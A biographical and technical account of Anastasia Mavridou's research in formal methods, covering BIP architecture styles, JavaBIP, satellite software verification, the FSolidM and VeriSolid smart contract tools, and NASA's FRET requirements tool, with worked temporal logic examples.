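# Anastasia Mavridou: from component-based design at EPFL to requirements research at NASA Ames

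## Education and doctoral work on software architectures, 2004 to 2016

Anastasia Mavridou is a computer scientist who works on formal methods, which describe software mathematically and check by proof or exhaustive search that it has stated properties. She works for the contractor KBR at NASA Ames Research Center in California and is a co-author of *Robust Software Engineering at NASA Ames Research Center* (Hulse, Irshad and colleagues, 2025). The Robust Software Engineering group aims to make NASA's mission software more reliable, according to NASA's *Robust Software Engineering* page. At Ames she mainly studies requirements, the statements of what a system must do that engineers write before they build it and later use to judge it. Much of her work goes into FRET, NASA's open-source tool for writing, formalizing and analysing requirements. Her doctorate, at the Swiss federal institute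 of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), instead concerned ways of assembling software from parts so that the whole has a wanted property from the outset.

### Two tasks and one critical section

Two tasks in a program might share a resource, such as a region of memory, that only one of them may use at a time. The part of a task's run in which it uses the resource is its critical section, and the two tasks must never be in their critical sections at the same time. Programmers call this requirement mutual exclusion.

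A finite state machine, a fixed set of states and the allowed transitions between them, can model each task. The machine has two states, *sleep* and *work*, and *work* is the critical section. The transition *begin* leads from *sleep* to *work*, and *finish* leads back. Two such machines side by side have four joint states. Nothing yet prevents the second task from beginning before the first finishes, which would put both in *work* and break the requirement.

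Temporal logic makes the requirement exact. It adds to ordinary logic operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", for stating how a system may behave over time. In the version that Mavridou uses, Computation Tree Logic, mutual exclusion is the formula

AG ¬(cs₁ ∧ cs₂)

where cs₁ is true whenever task 1 is in its critical section. The A ranges over all possible runs of the system and the G over all moments of a run, so the formula means: on every run, at every moment, not both. A property of this kind, that something bad never happens, is a safety property. That something good eventually happens, for instance that a waiting task gets its turn, is a liveness property, and the formula above does nothing for it. Two tasks that slept for ever would satisfy it perfectly.

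Model checking automatically explores all reachable states of a model to test whether a temporal logic formula holds. On the uncoordinated pair, a model checker finds the bad state after two steps, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of tasks. Ten two-state tasks have 1,024 joint states, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. In her doctoral thesis, *Modelling Architecture Styles*, Mavridou (2016) considers it practically infeasible for this reason to verify a large concurrent system after it is built. She instead pursues correctness by construction, in which a property follows from the way a system is built and need not be checked on the finished system.

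### From Thessaloniki to Lausanne

Mavridou studied the security of industrial systems before she turned to software architectures. According to the CV in her doctoral thesis, she took a five-year diploma in electrical and computer engineering at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki (2004 to 2010) and wrote her diploma thesis on policies and standards for protecting critical infrastructure. In the summer of 2008 she programmed Siemens industrial controllers at an electrical company in Istanbul.

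Mavridou then did a master's degree on the smart grid, the electricity network with digital measurement and control, under Mauricio Papa at the University of Tulsa (2010 to 2012). As a research assistant there, she built a monitoring system that collected traffic from industrial control networks and searched it for anomalous behaviour. The dblp bibliography page *Anastasia Mavridou* lists two papers on the smart grid that she wrote with Papa, from 2011 and 2012.

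Mavridou's doctorate, from September 2012 to December 2016, turned from monitoring running systems to system design. Joseph Sifakis and Simon Bliudze supervised it together. Sifakis had shared the 2007 Turing Award for the development of model checking, but he argued for relying less on checking finished systems. Mavridou spent these years in their laboratory, apart from a summer visit to Janos Sztipanovits at Vanderbilt University in 2015.

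### The example in BIP

The laboratory's framework, BIP (Behaviour, Interaction, Priority), separates the work of each task from the coordination between tasks. Programmers usually coordinate tasks with locks and similar mechanisms scattered through the code, and have to think about both at once.

In the behaviour layer, each component is a finite state machine whose transitions carry labels called ports. The two tasks already have this form, with the ports *begin* and *finish*. The interaction layer lists which ports fire together. An interaction takes place only when every component involved is in a state that allows its port to fire, and then all of them move in one indivisible step. When several interactions are possible at once, the priority layer can favour one over another.

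For mutual exclusion, the designer adds a third component, a manager with the states *free* and *taken* and the ports *take* and *release*. Four connectors link each task's *begin* to *take* and each task's *finish* to *release*. When task 1 begins, the manager moves to *taken* in the same step. Task 2 then cannot begin until task 1 finishes, because *take* is available only when the manager is *free*. Bliudze (2024) draws all eight joint states of the three machines in *Contributions to the Rigorous Design of Concurrent Component-Based Software and Systems*. If both tasks start asleep and the manager starts free, only three of these states can be reached, and none of the three has both tasks working. The example needs no priorities. If both tasks are ready to begin, either may go first, though a designer could add a rule to decide which.

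Take the tasks away, and the manager and its connectors remain, with two empty places. This is an architecture in the BIP sense: a reusable coordination scheme that, applied to components, enforces a stated property on their joint behaviour. Other components can fill the places, provided they meet an assumption that Mavridou writes as

AG (finishᵢ → A[¬csᵢ W beginᵢ])

Under this formula, a task that has fired *finish* stays out of its critical section unless it fires *begin* again. W is a "weak until", so *begin* may never come. The formula alone is slightly too weak, because a task that could fire *finish* while asleep would satisfy it and would release the manager while the other task was still at work. Mavridou closes this gap through the behaviour of the components, which allows only the task that acquired the resource to release it. The guarantee therefore depends on conditions that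 someone has to verify for each new component.

### Two languages for architecture styles

The architecture above has exactly two places. An architecture style is a family of architectures that enforce the same property for any number of components. The mutual exclusion style has one manager, n tasks and 2n connectors, and its property is that no two different tasks i and j are ever in their critical sections together:

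AG ¬⋁ᵢ≠ⱼ (csᵢ ∧ csⱼ)

About half of the thesis concerns how to write such a family down, and it offers two languages for the purpose.

Configuration logic is the more powerful. Its formulas describe configurations, a configuration being a set of interactions, in effect one complete wiring of the components. A basic formula such as "*begin* with *take*" holds of a wiring if every interaction in the wiring fits it. Under that rule ordinary "and" is no use for adding connectors: "*begin* with *take*, and *finish* with *release*" would call for interactions that contain all four ports, and no task can begin and finish in one step. Hence the coalescing operator +. A configuration γ satisfies f₁ + f₂ if it is the union of two parts, γ = γ₁ ∪ γ₂, such that γ₁ satisfies f₁ and γ₂ satisfies f₂. With it, the core of the mutual exclusion style is

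∃m:Manager. Σb:B. ((b.begin m.take) + (b.finish m.release))

where B is the type of the tasks and Σ repeats the + over all of them. Further clauses exclude a second manager and stray connections, such as two tasks that begin in the same step.

Mavridou gives a complete set of axioms and a normal form for the basic logic, which has no quantifiers, and from these she derives a procedure for deciding whether an architecture satisfies a formula. Adding quantifiers over single components lets formulas cover any number of tasks. Some styles also need quantifiers over sets of components, without which a formula cannot distinguish a single square grid of components from several small grids. In *A Semantic Framework for Architecture Modelling*, a companion EPFL thesis under the same supervisors, Baranov (2017) implements the decision procedure in the rewriting system Maude.

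Mavridou notes that practitioners tend to find formal languages hard to master, and she offers architecture diagrams as an answer. A diagram shows each type of component once, with its number of instances, and one line for each kind of connector. Each end of the line is labeled m:d. The multiplicity m is the number of instances of that port in each connector, and the degree d is the number of connectors to which each instance of the port belongs. For mutual exclusion, the line between *begin* and *take* is labeled 1:1 at *begin* and 1:n at *take*. Every connector joins one *begin* to one *take*. Each task's *begin* belongs to one connector, and the manager's only *take* belongs to all n connectors.

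The two numbers are easy to confuse, but an example from the thesis shows the difference. Suppose one component has a port p and three others each have a port q. With 1:1 at p and 3:1 at q, a single connector joins all four ports, so the three q components can act only together. With 1:3 at p and 1:1 at q, three connectors each join p to a different q port, and the q components take turns.

Some combinations of numbers describe no architecture. If a port has n instances, its end of the line requires n·d/m connectors, and all ends must give the same whole number. For example, a line joining three components to two, with 1:1 at both ends, would need three connectors at one end and two at the other. For mutual exclusion, both ends give n. Mavridou proves that simple diagrams, those with fixed numbers, describe at least one architecture exactly when this condition and two others hold: no connector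 may need more instances of a port than exist, and there must be enough distinct connectors to make up the total. Similar conditions cover diagrams with intervals in place of fixed numbers, but not the richer classes, in which a diagram can single out particular instances (to arrange components in a ring, for example). For those she relies on her translation of diagrams into configuration logic, which covers every diagram.

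### JavaBIP

JavaBIP, which Mavridou developed with Bliudze, Radoslaw Szymanek and Alina Zolotukhina, extends this kind of coordination from models to running Java programs, without access to their source code. The developer writes a separate Java class for each type of component. Annotations in the class describe a finite state machine, and the class's methods call functions that the component already makes available to other programs. A configuration file lists which other ports each port requires and which it accepts. At run time an engine collects the transitions open to each component, combines them with these rules into one Boolean formula, solves the formula and triggers the corresponding calls.

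The running example in the thesis is a set of data-transfer routes in Apache Camel, an integration library. Each route fits into memory alone, but several together can exhaust it. Mavridou adds a monitor component that keeps a running total of memory use, and a connector between each route's *on* port and the monitor's *add* port. If the next route would push the total to the limit, *add* is unavailable and the route stays off. JavaBIP treats a route finishing its batch of data as a spontaneous transition, an event that the engine registers but cannot schedule.

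With 75 components, an engine cycle in this example took 4.1 milliseconds on average, or 7.0 when the components also exchanged data. A wireless audio protocol, used as a stress test, allows 1.17 × 10²⁴ different interactions at the same size, and a cycle took 114 milliseconds. One Camel route needed 113 milliseconds to transfer a 3-kilobyte file, so the overhead is small for the routes and considerable for the protocol. Every decision passes through one central engine, and Mavridou names a distributed version as future work. Another limitation is that the state machine in the annotations is the developer's description of the component, and the component may behave differently. In 2024, Bliudze still listed the agreement between model and software as an open problem.

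### The satellite studies

The largest test of the approach was CubETH, a nanosatellite built to the CubeSat standard. Mavridou and her co-authors modelled the software of its command and data management subsystem, which collects engineering data from the other subsystems, stores or transmits it, and resets the watchdog timers. They identified nine recurring coordination patterns, including mutual exclusion, failure monitoring and mode management, and drew each as an architecture diagram. The resulting BIP model has 155 connectors and 49 components, of which 22 carry out the satellite's functions and 27 are coordinators that come from these patterns.

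For example, two of the requirements are that the satellite must transmit its housekeeping data when it has line-of-sight communication and write the data to flash memory when it does not. A mode management architecture with two modes enforces this. The component that handles the data also uses a library for composing messages, which a client-server architecture governs. Both architectures attach a connector to the same port of the component. Combining the architectures merges the two connectors into one with three ports, and the request goes out only when both architectures permit it.

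Safety properties survive combination because of this merging. An architecture only removes behaviour. The combined system can take a step only if each architecture permits its own part of the step, so each architecture alone would also have permitted its part of every run. If an architecture alone never allows a bad state, the combination cannot reach that state either. Baranov proves this result in his thesis, and Mavridou builds on it. The combination keeps the guarantees of each architecture but adds none. In Bliudze's example, one architecture prevents tasks 1 and 2 from working simultaneously, and another does the same for tasks 2 and 3. Tasks 1 and 3 can still work simultaneously unless a third architecture prevents it.

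Combining architectures does not preserve freedom from deadlock in the same way. A deadlock is a state in which no component can move. Two architectures may each allow the system to proceed, but if they have no permitted move in common, their combination leaves it in deadlock. Bliudze illustrates this with a lift that has two requirements. When full, it must ignore calls from outside and stop only at floors that its passengers have selected. It must also give calls from the second floor priority over all others. Each requirement is workable alone, but together they can bring the lift to a standstill when it is full and somebody on the second floor calls it.

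The CubETH team therefore had to check the combined model for deadlocks, and used a tool called D-Finder. It searches a set of states that includes every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, so it can raise false alarms but cannot miss a real deadlock. D-Finder found no potential deadlocks in the full model, in what Mavridou describes as a very short time.

To increase confidence, the team checked the safety properties with the model checker nuXmv, although this should not have been necessary. nuXmv ran out of memory after four days on the whole model. The team then divided the model into nine subsystems. The smallest, the error log, has two reachable states, and the three largest have 77,274 each. All 38 properties held.

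Results about the subsystems carry over to the whole satellite because of how the team divided the model. Where a connector crossed a subsystem's boundary, they kept only the part inside. Components in the subsystem then no longer wait for partners outside it, so the subsystem can do everything it does within the satellite, and more. All the formulas concern every run (the A in AG), so a formula that holds on every run of the isolated subsystem also holds on the runs possible within the satellite. The argument depends on the model having no priorities, since an added interaction with high priority could have suppressed a genuine one. It would not work for proving the absence of deadlock, because an isolated subsystem may avoid deadlock only through behavior that is impossible within the satellite.

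Mavridou acknowledges that the study omits one stage of the design process, the formalization of the requirements. A person read each requirement in English and judged which architecture would satisfy it. The proofs begin after that judgement and would not reveal an error in it. Her later work on FRET addresses this step.

The second satellite, Sentinel 3, belongs to an Earth observation mission of the European Space Agency. Its requirements are confidential, and the thesis includes neither the requirements nor the model, so outsiders cannot repeat the study. Mavridou reports that she and her colleagues reused the CubETH styles, that the model consists mostly of architectures generated from them, and that the essential safety properties held by construction. This is some evidence that the styles are useful beyond one small satellite. But the thesis does not report the size of the model, the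 share of requirements that the styles covered, or the effort involved. The same team also did both studies, so it remains unclear from this work whether engineers who did not invent the styles could use them.

In 2017, Mavridou, Bliudze and Valentin Rutz, whose master's thesis she supervised, extended JavaBIP so that components can join and leave a running system. The European Space Agency's Catalogue of System and Software Properties project, which had partly funded the research on styles, produced a design process that starts from requirement templates and ends in C++ code, using a software library to apply and combine architectures. Bliudze also describes a refined failure-monitoring architecture, which waits for a set interval before requesting a reset, and two applications of JavaBIP under development in 2024, in cloud computing and in software that comes in many variants. All of this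 work comes from the original collaborators, so it is evidence that they have kept using the method, but not that other groups have adopted it.

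## Design tools and smart contracts at Vanderbilt, 2015 to 2019

Mavridou first worked at Vanderbilt University's Institute for Software Integrated Systems, in Nashville, as a doctoral student. According to the CV attached to her thesis, Janos Sztipanovits supervised her there from June to August 2015, while she modelled the architecture styles of Greybus, a protocol from Google's Project Ara. He later sat on her thesis jury. She returned to the institute after her doctorate. The conference page *Design Studio for Rigorous System Design using Architecture Styles and BIP* (2017) describes her as a "Postdoc" working with Sztipanovits, and her papers list Vanderbilt as her affiliation up to early 2019.

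### DesignBIP

Designers had to write BIP models as text, without a dedicated editor. Mavridou built a graphical editor with Sztipanovits and Sifakis, her former supervisor. *WebGME-BIP* (Mavridou, Sifakis and Sztipanovits, 2017) presented an early version, named after WebGME, the web-based modelling platform it was built on. *DesignBIP* (2018), by the same three, described the tool under its final name.

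The user draws a finite state machine for each type of component and an architecture diagram that shows how the types connect. The user then writes Java code for what each transition does and for its guard, the condition under which it may fire. The architecture diagrams are the same as in the thesis, except that they add triggers. A trigger port can fire alone or with any of the other ports on its connector, so a component can broadcast a message even when no other component is ready to receive it.

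DesignBIP checks that each state machine has exactly one initial state and that no transition lacks a source or a destination. It also has to check the architecture diagram, because the JavaBIP engine needs one definite wiring and a diagram may describe several. Suppose that two components have a port p, two others have a port q, and both ends of the line carry the label 1:1. The first p can pair with either q, which gives two possible wirings. With a degree of 2 at both ends, every p connects to every q, and only one wiring remains. In general, a diagram has exactly one wiring when no connector needs more instances of a port than exist and, for every port p on a line,

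nₚ · dₚ / mₚ = ∏ C(n_q, m_q)

where n is the number of instances, m the multiplicity and d the degree, C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n, and the product runs over all ports on the line. The left side is the number of connectors that the diagram demands, and the right side is the number that could exist. A diagram therefore passes only if it demands every possible connector. Mutual exclusion passes, since n tasks and one manager allow n connectors of each kind and the diagram demands all n. A design that gives each of two clients a server of its own fails, and DesignBIP cannot run it.

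The tool turns a correct model into a Java file for each component type and an XML file for the connections. The JavaBIP engine runs these files, and the editor replays the run by highlighting states and transitions. Each project comes with a library of patterns. To impose mutual exclusion on two processes, the user inserts the mutual exclusion pattern and sets n to 2. Mavridou and colleagues left integrating verification tools to future work, so the 2018 version could run a model but not check it against a temporal logic formula.

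### Why contracts are hard to repair

Mavridou applied the same method, drawing state machines and generating code from them, to smart contracts, programs in which mistakes are unusually costly. The Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central authority, stores these programs and runs them whenever a user or another contract calls one of their functions. A contract can hold and pay out ether, Ethereum's currency.

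Once a contract is on the ledger, nobody can change its code, not even its creator. Faulty transactions can't be removed either, unless the participants agree to continue from a different version of the ledger. Developers can get around the ban on changing code by keeping the working code in a second contract, which they can later replace. But users then have no guarantee that the terms they accepted will stay in force.

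Mavridou wrote *Designing Secure Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2018) with Aron Laszka, a computer scientist at the University of Houston who had earlier proofread her thesis. The paper cites an automated analysis of 19,336 deployed contracts that found at least one security issue in 8,333 of them. In 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, from a contract named The DAO. Mavridou and Laszka's tool, FSolidM, is meant to keep security flaws out of new contracts, not to find them in existing ones.

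### FSolidM

The running example is a blind auction. Each bidder pays a deposit and submits a hash, a scrambled form of the bid that conceals the amount but lets the contract verify it later. When bidding closes, the bidders reveal their amounts. The highest bid covered by its deposit wins, and everyone withdraws what is left of their money.

In FSolidM the developer draws this contract with four states: accepting bids, revealing bids, finished and cancelled. The transition *close* leads from accepting bids to revealing bids, and its guard requires that five days have passed since the contract's creation. *Finish* leads from revealing bids to finished, after ten days. *Bid* and *reveal* leave the state unchanged. So do *withdraw*, which lets bidders recover their money after a finished auction, and *unbid*, which does the same after a cancelled one.

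FSolidM turns each transition into one function in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language. The function first checks that the contract is in the transition's starting state, then checks the guard, runs the developer's statements and sets the new state. If a check fails, Ethereum undoes the whole call. A bid that arrives after *close* therefore has no effect, and the developer does not have to remember to write the state check.

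Plugins add further protection. The main one prevents re-entrancy, the weakness behind the attack on The DAO. The auction's *withdraw* function pays the bidder before setting the bidder's balance to zero. If the bidder is a contract, the payment can trigger that contract's code, which can call *withdraw* again before the balance is cleared. The locking plugin adds a true-or-false variable to the auction contract. Each function stops immediately if the variable is true. Otherwise, it sets the variable to true on entry and back to false on exit, so a second call cannot run until the first has finished.

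A second plugin, the transition counter, deals with the order of calls. A user cannot know which other calls Ethereum will execute first, and the contract may have changed by the time the user's call runs. The plugin requires each call to carry the next number in a sequence, so a call runs only in the state the user expected. However, when several bidders send the same number, only one succeeds. Other plugins trigger transitions at set times, restrict functions to administrators and notify users of events.

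Ethereum charges for computation in units of "gas", so these protections cost money. Locking added about 10,700 gas to each call, and the counter added about 5,600. Locking alone raised the cost of *unbid*, the cheapest function, by 54% and the cost of *reveal*, the most expensive, by 16%.

### VeriSolid

FSolidM reproduces the developer's drawing, including any mistakes in it. *VeriSolid* (Mavridou, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to check the drawing. Mavridou and Laszka built it with Abhishek Dubey of Vanderbilt and Emmanouela Stachtiari of the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, who had worked on the CubETH satellite study. They first wrote a mathematical definition of how a contract executes, including calls that fail, which FSolidM lacked. The definition covers a subset of Solidity with loops, conditions and return statements.

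A model checker cannot process Solidity statements inside a transition, so VeriSolid expands each transition into a chain of smaller ones, with one statement each and a branch wherever the code branches. It then translates the expanded model into BIP, and the BIP model into input for nuXmv, the model checker that the satellite team had used. If a property fails, the developer sees a sequence of steps that violates it and corrects the drawing. When all the properties hold, VeriSolid generates the Solidity code.

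The guarantee that the code behaves as the model does depends on several translations being correct. Mavridou and colleagues prove that the original and expanded models are equivalent, in the sense that each step that changes the ledger in one has a counterpart with the same effect in the other, ignoring the small steps in between. They give no proof for the translation into BIP, which maps states and transitions one to one, and rely on earlier work for the translation from BIP to the model checker. The code generator follows their definition of execution, so whether the generated code matches the model depends on whether that definition matches real Solidity and whether the generator is correct.

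VeriSolid checks every model for deadlock without being asked. For other properties the developer fills in sentence templates, five for safety and two for liveness, or writes temporal logic directly. On the blind auction, the team checked four safety properties of the original model:

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| No bids after the close | AG(close → AG ¬bid) |
| No cancellation after the finish | AG(finish → AG ¬(cancelABB ∨ cancelRB)) |
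| No withdrawal before the finish | A[¬withdraw W finish] |
| No finish before the close | A[¬finish W close] |

Here *cancelABB* and *cancelRB* are the cancellations from the bidding and revealing states. All four properties held on a model with 54 reachable states. The team verified two more properties, about individual statements, on the expanded model, which has 161 reachable states. One has the form AG(p → AX A[¬p W r]), where AX means "from the next step on, on every run". In this property, p is the payment in *withdraw* and r is the reset of the balance, so the balance must be reset before any second payment. Neither model can deadlock. None of the six properties concerns the amount of money transferred.

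VeriSolid has built-in protection against re-entrancy, which moves the contract to a temporary state where it accepts no calls before a function's statements run. This part of the tool is the closest to the EPFL work on correctness by construction. For most other properties, "correct by design" means that a model checker has examined the model before the code exists. In her thesis, Mavridou had dismissed verification after the fact as impractical for large concurrent systems, but a single contract is small enough to check in full.

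The team also verified, on a simplified nine-state model of The DAO, that a second payment must wait for the balance to change. This is evidence that a contract built with VeriSolid would have resisted the attack, but it does not show that VeriSolid can find the flaw in the original. Two versions of the game King of the Ether Throne failed a liveness property because a player who pays for the throne may never receive it. The largest contract, the core of an energy-trading platform, has 3,487 reachable states, and each check took seconds.

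All of these models simplify the data. Because input can take infinitely many values, VeriSolid ignores variables that depend on it and lets any guard that uses them be either true or false. If a function has one branch for x < 0 and another for x > 0, the model includes a run through both, which is impossible in the real contract. As with the satellite's subsystems, a safety property that holds for this larger model also holds for the real system, but a failure may be a false alarm.

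For liveness, the authors argue the reverse, that a violation in the model is also a violation in the contract, because the contract cannot reach a state that the larger model cannot reach. This is true of reachability, but their template for "p will eventually happen after q", AG(q → AF p), requires p to follow q on every run, and a run that exists only in the model can violate it. A reported violation therefore still has to be compared with the code. The authors also infer that the contract is free of deadlock if the model is. Extra behaviour in the model can hide a deadlock, as in the satellite study, so this inference depends on the model also including the runs in which guards fail.

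The ban on re-entrancy is a limitation, since some re-entrant calls are harmless. Mavridou and her co-authors consider this a minor drawback given the simpler contracts and fast checks it allows. They also acknowledge that VeriSolid handles only one contract at a time, and name interacting contracts as the next step.

### Several contracts at once

Mavridou took that step after moving to NASA Ames, working with Laszka and with Keerthi Nelaturu and Andreas Veneris of the University of Toronto. Their 2020 paper, *Verified Development and Deployment of Multiple Interacting Smart Contracts with VeriSolid*, introduced deployment diagrams. These diagrams show each type of contract with its number of instances, and use arrows for the references that contracts hold to one another. Each arrow has a degree, which is the number of target contracts that each source contract refers to. Both numbers also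 appear in architecture diagrams.

The extended tool models each contract as a BIP component and each call as a connector between the caller and the function called. A coordinator component lets only one transaction run at a time, like the manager in the mutual exclusion architecture. Developers can also import existing Solidity code, which the tool converts into a model.

The team tested this on the Parity wallet, whose many copies all relied on one shared library contract. A design mistake let anyone become the library's owner and then destroy it. After this happened in 2017, the wallets could no longer send money, and about 514,000 ether remained stuck in them. The team already knew of the flaw, but the deadlock check found it without a property written for the purpose. The model checker returned a run in which one transaction destroys the library and the next calls a wallet function that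 needs it. Neither contract deadlocks without the other, so the original VeriSolid would not have found the flaw this way.

To keep the checks feasible, the extension still forbids re-entrant calls between contracts, and it now forbids recursion within them too. It supports only the kinds of call where a failure anywhere undoes the whole transaction.

### Token standards

Until then, developers had to come up with the properties themselves. Published standards already contain these properties for tokens, which are units of value that a contract issues and tracks. ERC20 covers interchangeable tokens and ERC721 covers unique ones. In *Correct-by-Design Interacting Smart Contracts and a Systematic Approach for Verifying ERC20*, Nelaturu, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) collected the sentences in each standard that contain "must" or "should", which gave five rules for ERC20 and twelve for ERC721.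 They translated all but one of the rules into temporal logic and checked the remaining rule by looking for a particular variable declaration.

One ERC20 rule is that a transfer should fail with an exception if the sender has too few tokens. The corresponding formula is

AG(p ∧ ¬r → ¬E[¬q U r])

where p is the call to the transfer function, q the balance check and r the function's return. E means "on some run" and U is "until", so the formula rules out any run that gets from the call to the return without passing the check.

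The tool downloads a deployed contract's code from its address and automatically checks it against these properties. The team found that 18% of the 267 ERC20 contracts it tested, and 4% of the 459 ERC721 contracts, failed at least one property. Most of the ERC20 failures were in contracts whose transfer function returns "false" when the balance is too low, where the standard calls for an exception. A program that ignores the returned value may record a payment that never took place. Nelaturu and colleagues treat "should" as an absolute requirement, but in such standards the word usually means a strong recommendation, so the 18% includes contracts that don't follow a recommendation but break no strict rule.

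## Requirements for aerospace software at NASA Ames, from 2019

For the token standards, Mavridou and her co-authors translated English sentences into temporal logic by hand. FRET, her main work at NASA Ames, automates such translations, mostly for aircraft and spacecraft software. She probably moved there in 2019, since by that November she was first author of a NASA technical memorandum on FRET.

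*Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, an early talk, lists Mavridou's affiliation as SGT, a contractor owned by KBR, and her later papers list only KBR. Contractor staff and NASA employees work in the same group on the same tools. A NASA contract funds Mavridou and her KBR colleague Andreas Katis, while Tom Pressburger works for NASA directly. Contractor staff can also take leading roles. Mavridou describes herself in her conference profile as FRET's technical lead, and Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2025) lists her as the tool's technical contact.

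FRET predates Mavridou's time at NASA. David Bushnell and Tanja de Jong worked on early prototypes. In *Using Requirement Templates to Automate Requirements Formalization* (2017), de Jong evaluated one of them on ten realistic specifications, and it formalized 94% of the requirements that a person could formalize by hand. The first open-source release was out by 2020. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, presented it, with Mavridou as third of six authors. Giannakopoulou, then at NASA Ames, has since left the team.

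Giannakopoulou, Pressburger, Mavridou and Johann Schumann developed the language and its translation into logic together. Mavridou is first author of the papers on connecting FRET to analysis tools, on the Lockheed Martin problems and on checking large sets of requirements part by part.

### One sentence, several requirements

Mavridou's early talk starts from a requirement that Lockheed Martin wrote for an autopilot: "Exceeding sensor limits shall latch an autopilot pullup". It applies only if the system is supported and has no failures, and the pilot has not taken over. She first replaces this long condition with one variable, *autopilot*. The rest is short but still ambiguous. The pull-up could be required the whole time the readings exceed their limits or only when they begin to exceed them, and it could be required immediately or later. "Latch" might also mean that the pull-up, once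 on, stays on.

These readings become different sentences in FRETish, FRET's restricted English. Mavridou gives versions of the "whenever" and "delay" sentences below, and the other two follow from the rules of the language.

| Reading | FRETish |
|---|---|
| Pull up whenever both conditions hold | Autopilot shall always satisfy (limits & autopilot) => pullup |
| Pull up at the moment both begin to hold | If limits & autopilot Autopilot shall immediately satisfy pullup |
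| Pull up after a delay | If limits & autopilot Autopilot shall after 1 step satisfy pullup |
| Pull up when both begin to hold, and never stop | If limits & autopilot Autopilot shall always satisfy pullup |

For the "whenever" reading, FRET produces the formula

G((limits ∧ autopilot) → pullup)

FRET also produces a version that replaces G with H, which means "at every moment up to now". Some analysis tools accept only one of the two forms, and a program that monitors a running system needs the past form because it has no data about the future.

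The reading in which both conditions begin to hold needs a longer formula. With φ for limits ∧ autopilot, it is

H((φ ∧ (Y¬φ ∨ FTP)) → pullup)

Y means "at the previous step", and FTP is true only at the first time point. The part before the arrow is therefore true whenever φ changes from false to true, and also at the first time point if φ is true there.

In the delayed version, "after 1 step" forbids the pull-up at the trigger and one step later, and requires it two steps later. Few engineers would guess this from the words. Each FRETish sentence has one meaning, but its writer can have a different one in mind. FRET therefore displays a paraphrase and a diagram of each requirement, and a simulator in which the user switches variables on and off and sees whether the requirement holds.

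Mavridou compared three readings of a requirement with Lockheed Martin's model of the autopilot, and the model satisfied none of them. While tracing the violations, she showed a version in which *autopilot* must also be true when the delayed pull-up occurs, which she described as very different from the initial requirement.

### From fields to formulas

A classic FRETish sentence has up to six fields. Component, shall and response are compulsory.

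| Field | Purpose | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The part of the run in which the requirement applies | Whole run; in, not in, before or after a mode; only in, only before or only after a mode |
| Condition | The event that triggers the response | Absent or present |
| Component | The part of the system responsible | Any name |
| Shall | Marks the sentence as an obligation | Fixed word |
| Timing | When the response is due | Immediately, at the next time point, always, never, eventually, for *n* steps, within *n* steps, after *n* steps, until *p*, before *p* |
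| Response | What the component must make true | Any logical expression without temporal operators |

The choices of scope, condition and timing determine the formula's shape. Each combination is a template key, and NASA (2022) counts 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 of them. In 2020 there were 112, because the language still lacked "next", "until" and "before". If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", which lets the component respond at any point within the scope.

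The "only" scopes prohibit behavior outside a specified period. In *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* (2022), Mavridou gives the example "Only after arming mode shall the system eventually satisfy fired". This means the system must not fire until arming mode has ended, but it need not fire afterwards.

FRET assembles each formula from pieces that belong to the separate fields. Mavridou, in *Let's speak FRETish* (2024), works through a requirement that, in cruising mode, the autopilot shall always maintain altitude if altitude hold is on. The general pattern is

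H(right → Y(base S left))

where S means "since". *Left* marks the first moment of the scope and *right* the first moment after it. For the scope "in cruising mode", they are

- left = cruising ∧ (FTP ∨ Y¬cruising)
- right = ¬cruising ∧ Y cruising

The timing "always" makes *base* the response itself. In words, whenever cruising mode has just ended, the response must have held at every step back to the start of the mode, including the start. A further clause handles a mode that is still on when the run stops. FRET then simplifies the result to

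H(cruising → (altitude_hold → maintain_altitude))

This construction makes the language easier to extend. To add a timing, the developers write the pieces for that timing instead of sixteen formulas, one for each combination of scope and condition. They generate the formulas in advance, and FRET fills in the user's variables.

Everything built on the formulas depends on their being correct, so the team tests them. It generates example runs, works out from the definition of FRETish whether each requirement should hold on them, and checks that the formulas give the same answers. It also checks that the past and future versions of the formulas agree. Because tests can miss cases, Conrad, Titolo and colleagues used the theorem prover PVS to prove that the past-time formulas match the language's meaning, in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (2022). Their co-authors include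 Giannakopoulou and Pressburger, but not Mavridou.

### Requirements that no system can meet

A requirement can be precise and still clash with another. Two further requirements for the Lockheed Martin autopilot say what it should do in its TRANSITION state:

- (state = TRANSITION ∧ standby) → next = STANDBY
- (state = TRANSITION ∧ supported ∧ good) → next = NOMINAL

*Standby* means the pilot is in control, and *good* means the sensor data is good. A system can easily meet either requirement, and on many runs it can meet both. But if the pilot takes control while the system is supported and the data is good, the next state would have to be STANDBY and NOMINAL at once. The system cannot prevent this because it controls neither the pilot nor the sensors.

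A consistency check that looks for one run satisfying both requirements would pass this pair. Realizability is stricter because it requires that some system can satisfy the whole set whatever inputs it receives. At every step, the system must have an acceptable output for each possible input, and that output must not leave it without an acceptable one later.

FRET passes this question to the model checkers JKind and Kind 2. If the answer is no, it searches for a minimal conflict, a group of requirements that becomes realizable if the user removes any one of them. The user can then use the simulator to replay a run that leads to the conflict. Here the conflict consists of both requirements, and a run of one step shows it. Adding ¬standby to the condition for NOMINAL resolves the conflict by giving the pilot precedence. The tool cannot determine whether the pilot should have precedence, because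 that is a design decision.

Large sets of requirements can overwhelm the model checkers. In 2021, Mavridou, Katis and colleagues developed a way to divide the requirements into smaller groups. FRET draws a graph with one node per requirement and links two nodes if their requirements constrain the same output. Groups with no link between them cannot conflict, because the system can choose their outputs independently. The team proved that checking the groups separately gives the correct result for the whole set. In Mavridou's example, twelve requirements fall into six groups.

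In a 2022 NASA comparison of six requirements tools, only FRET divided specifications in this way. Unlike two of the others, it did not handle liveness properties.

### The Lockheed Martin problems

The autopilot requirements come from ten problems that Lockheed Martin Aeronautics published to test formal methods tools. Each problem includes English requirements and a model in Simulink, a graphical environment for designing control systems. The smallest model has 45 blocks, and the largest, a complete aircraft with its autopilot, has 1,357.

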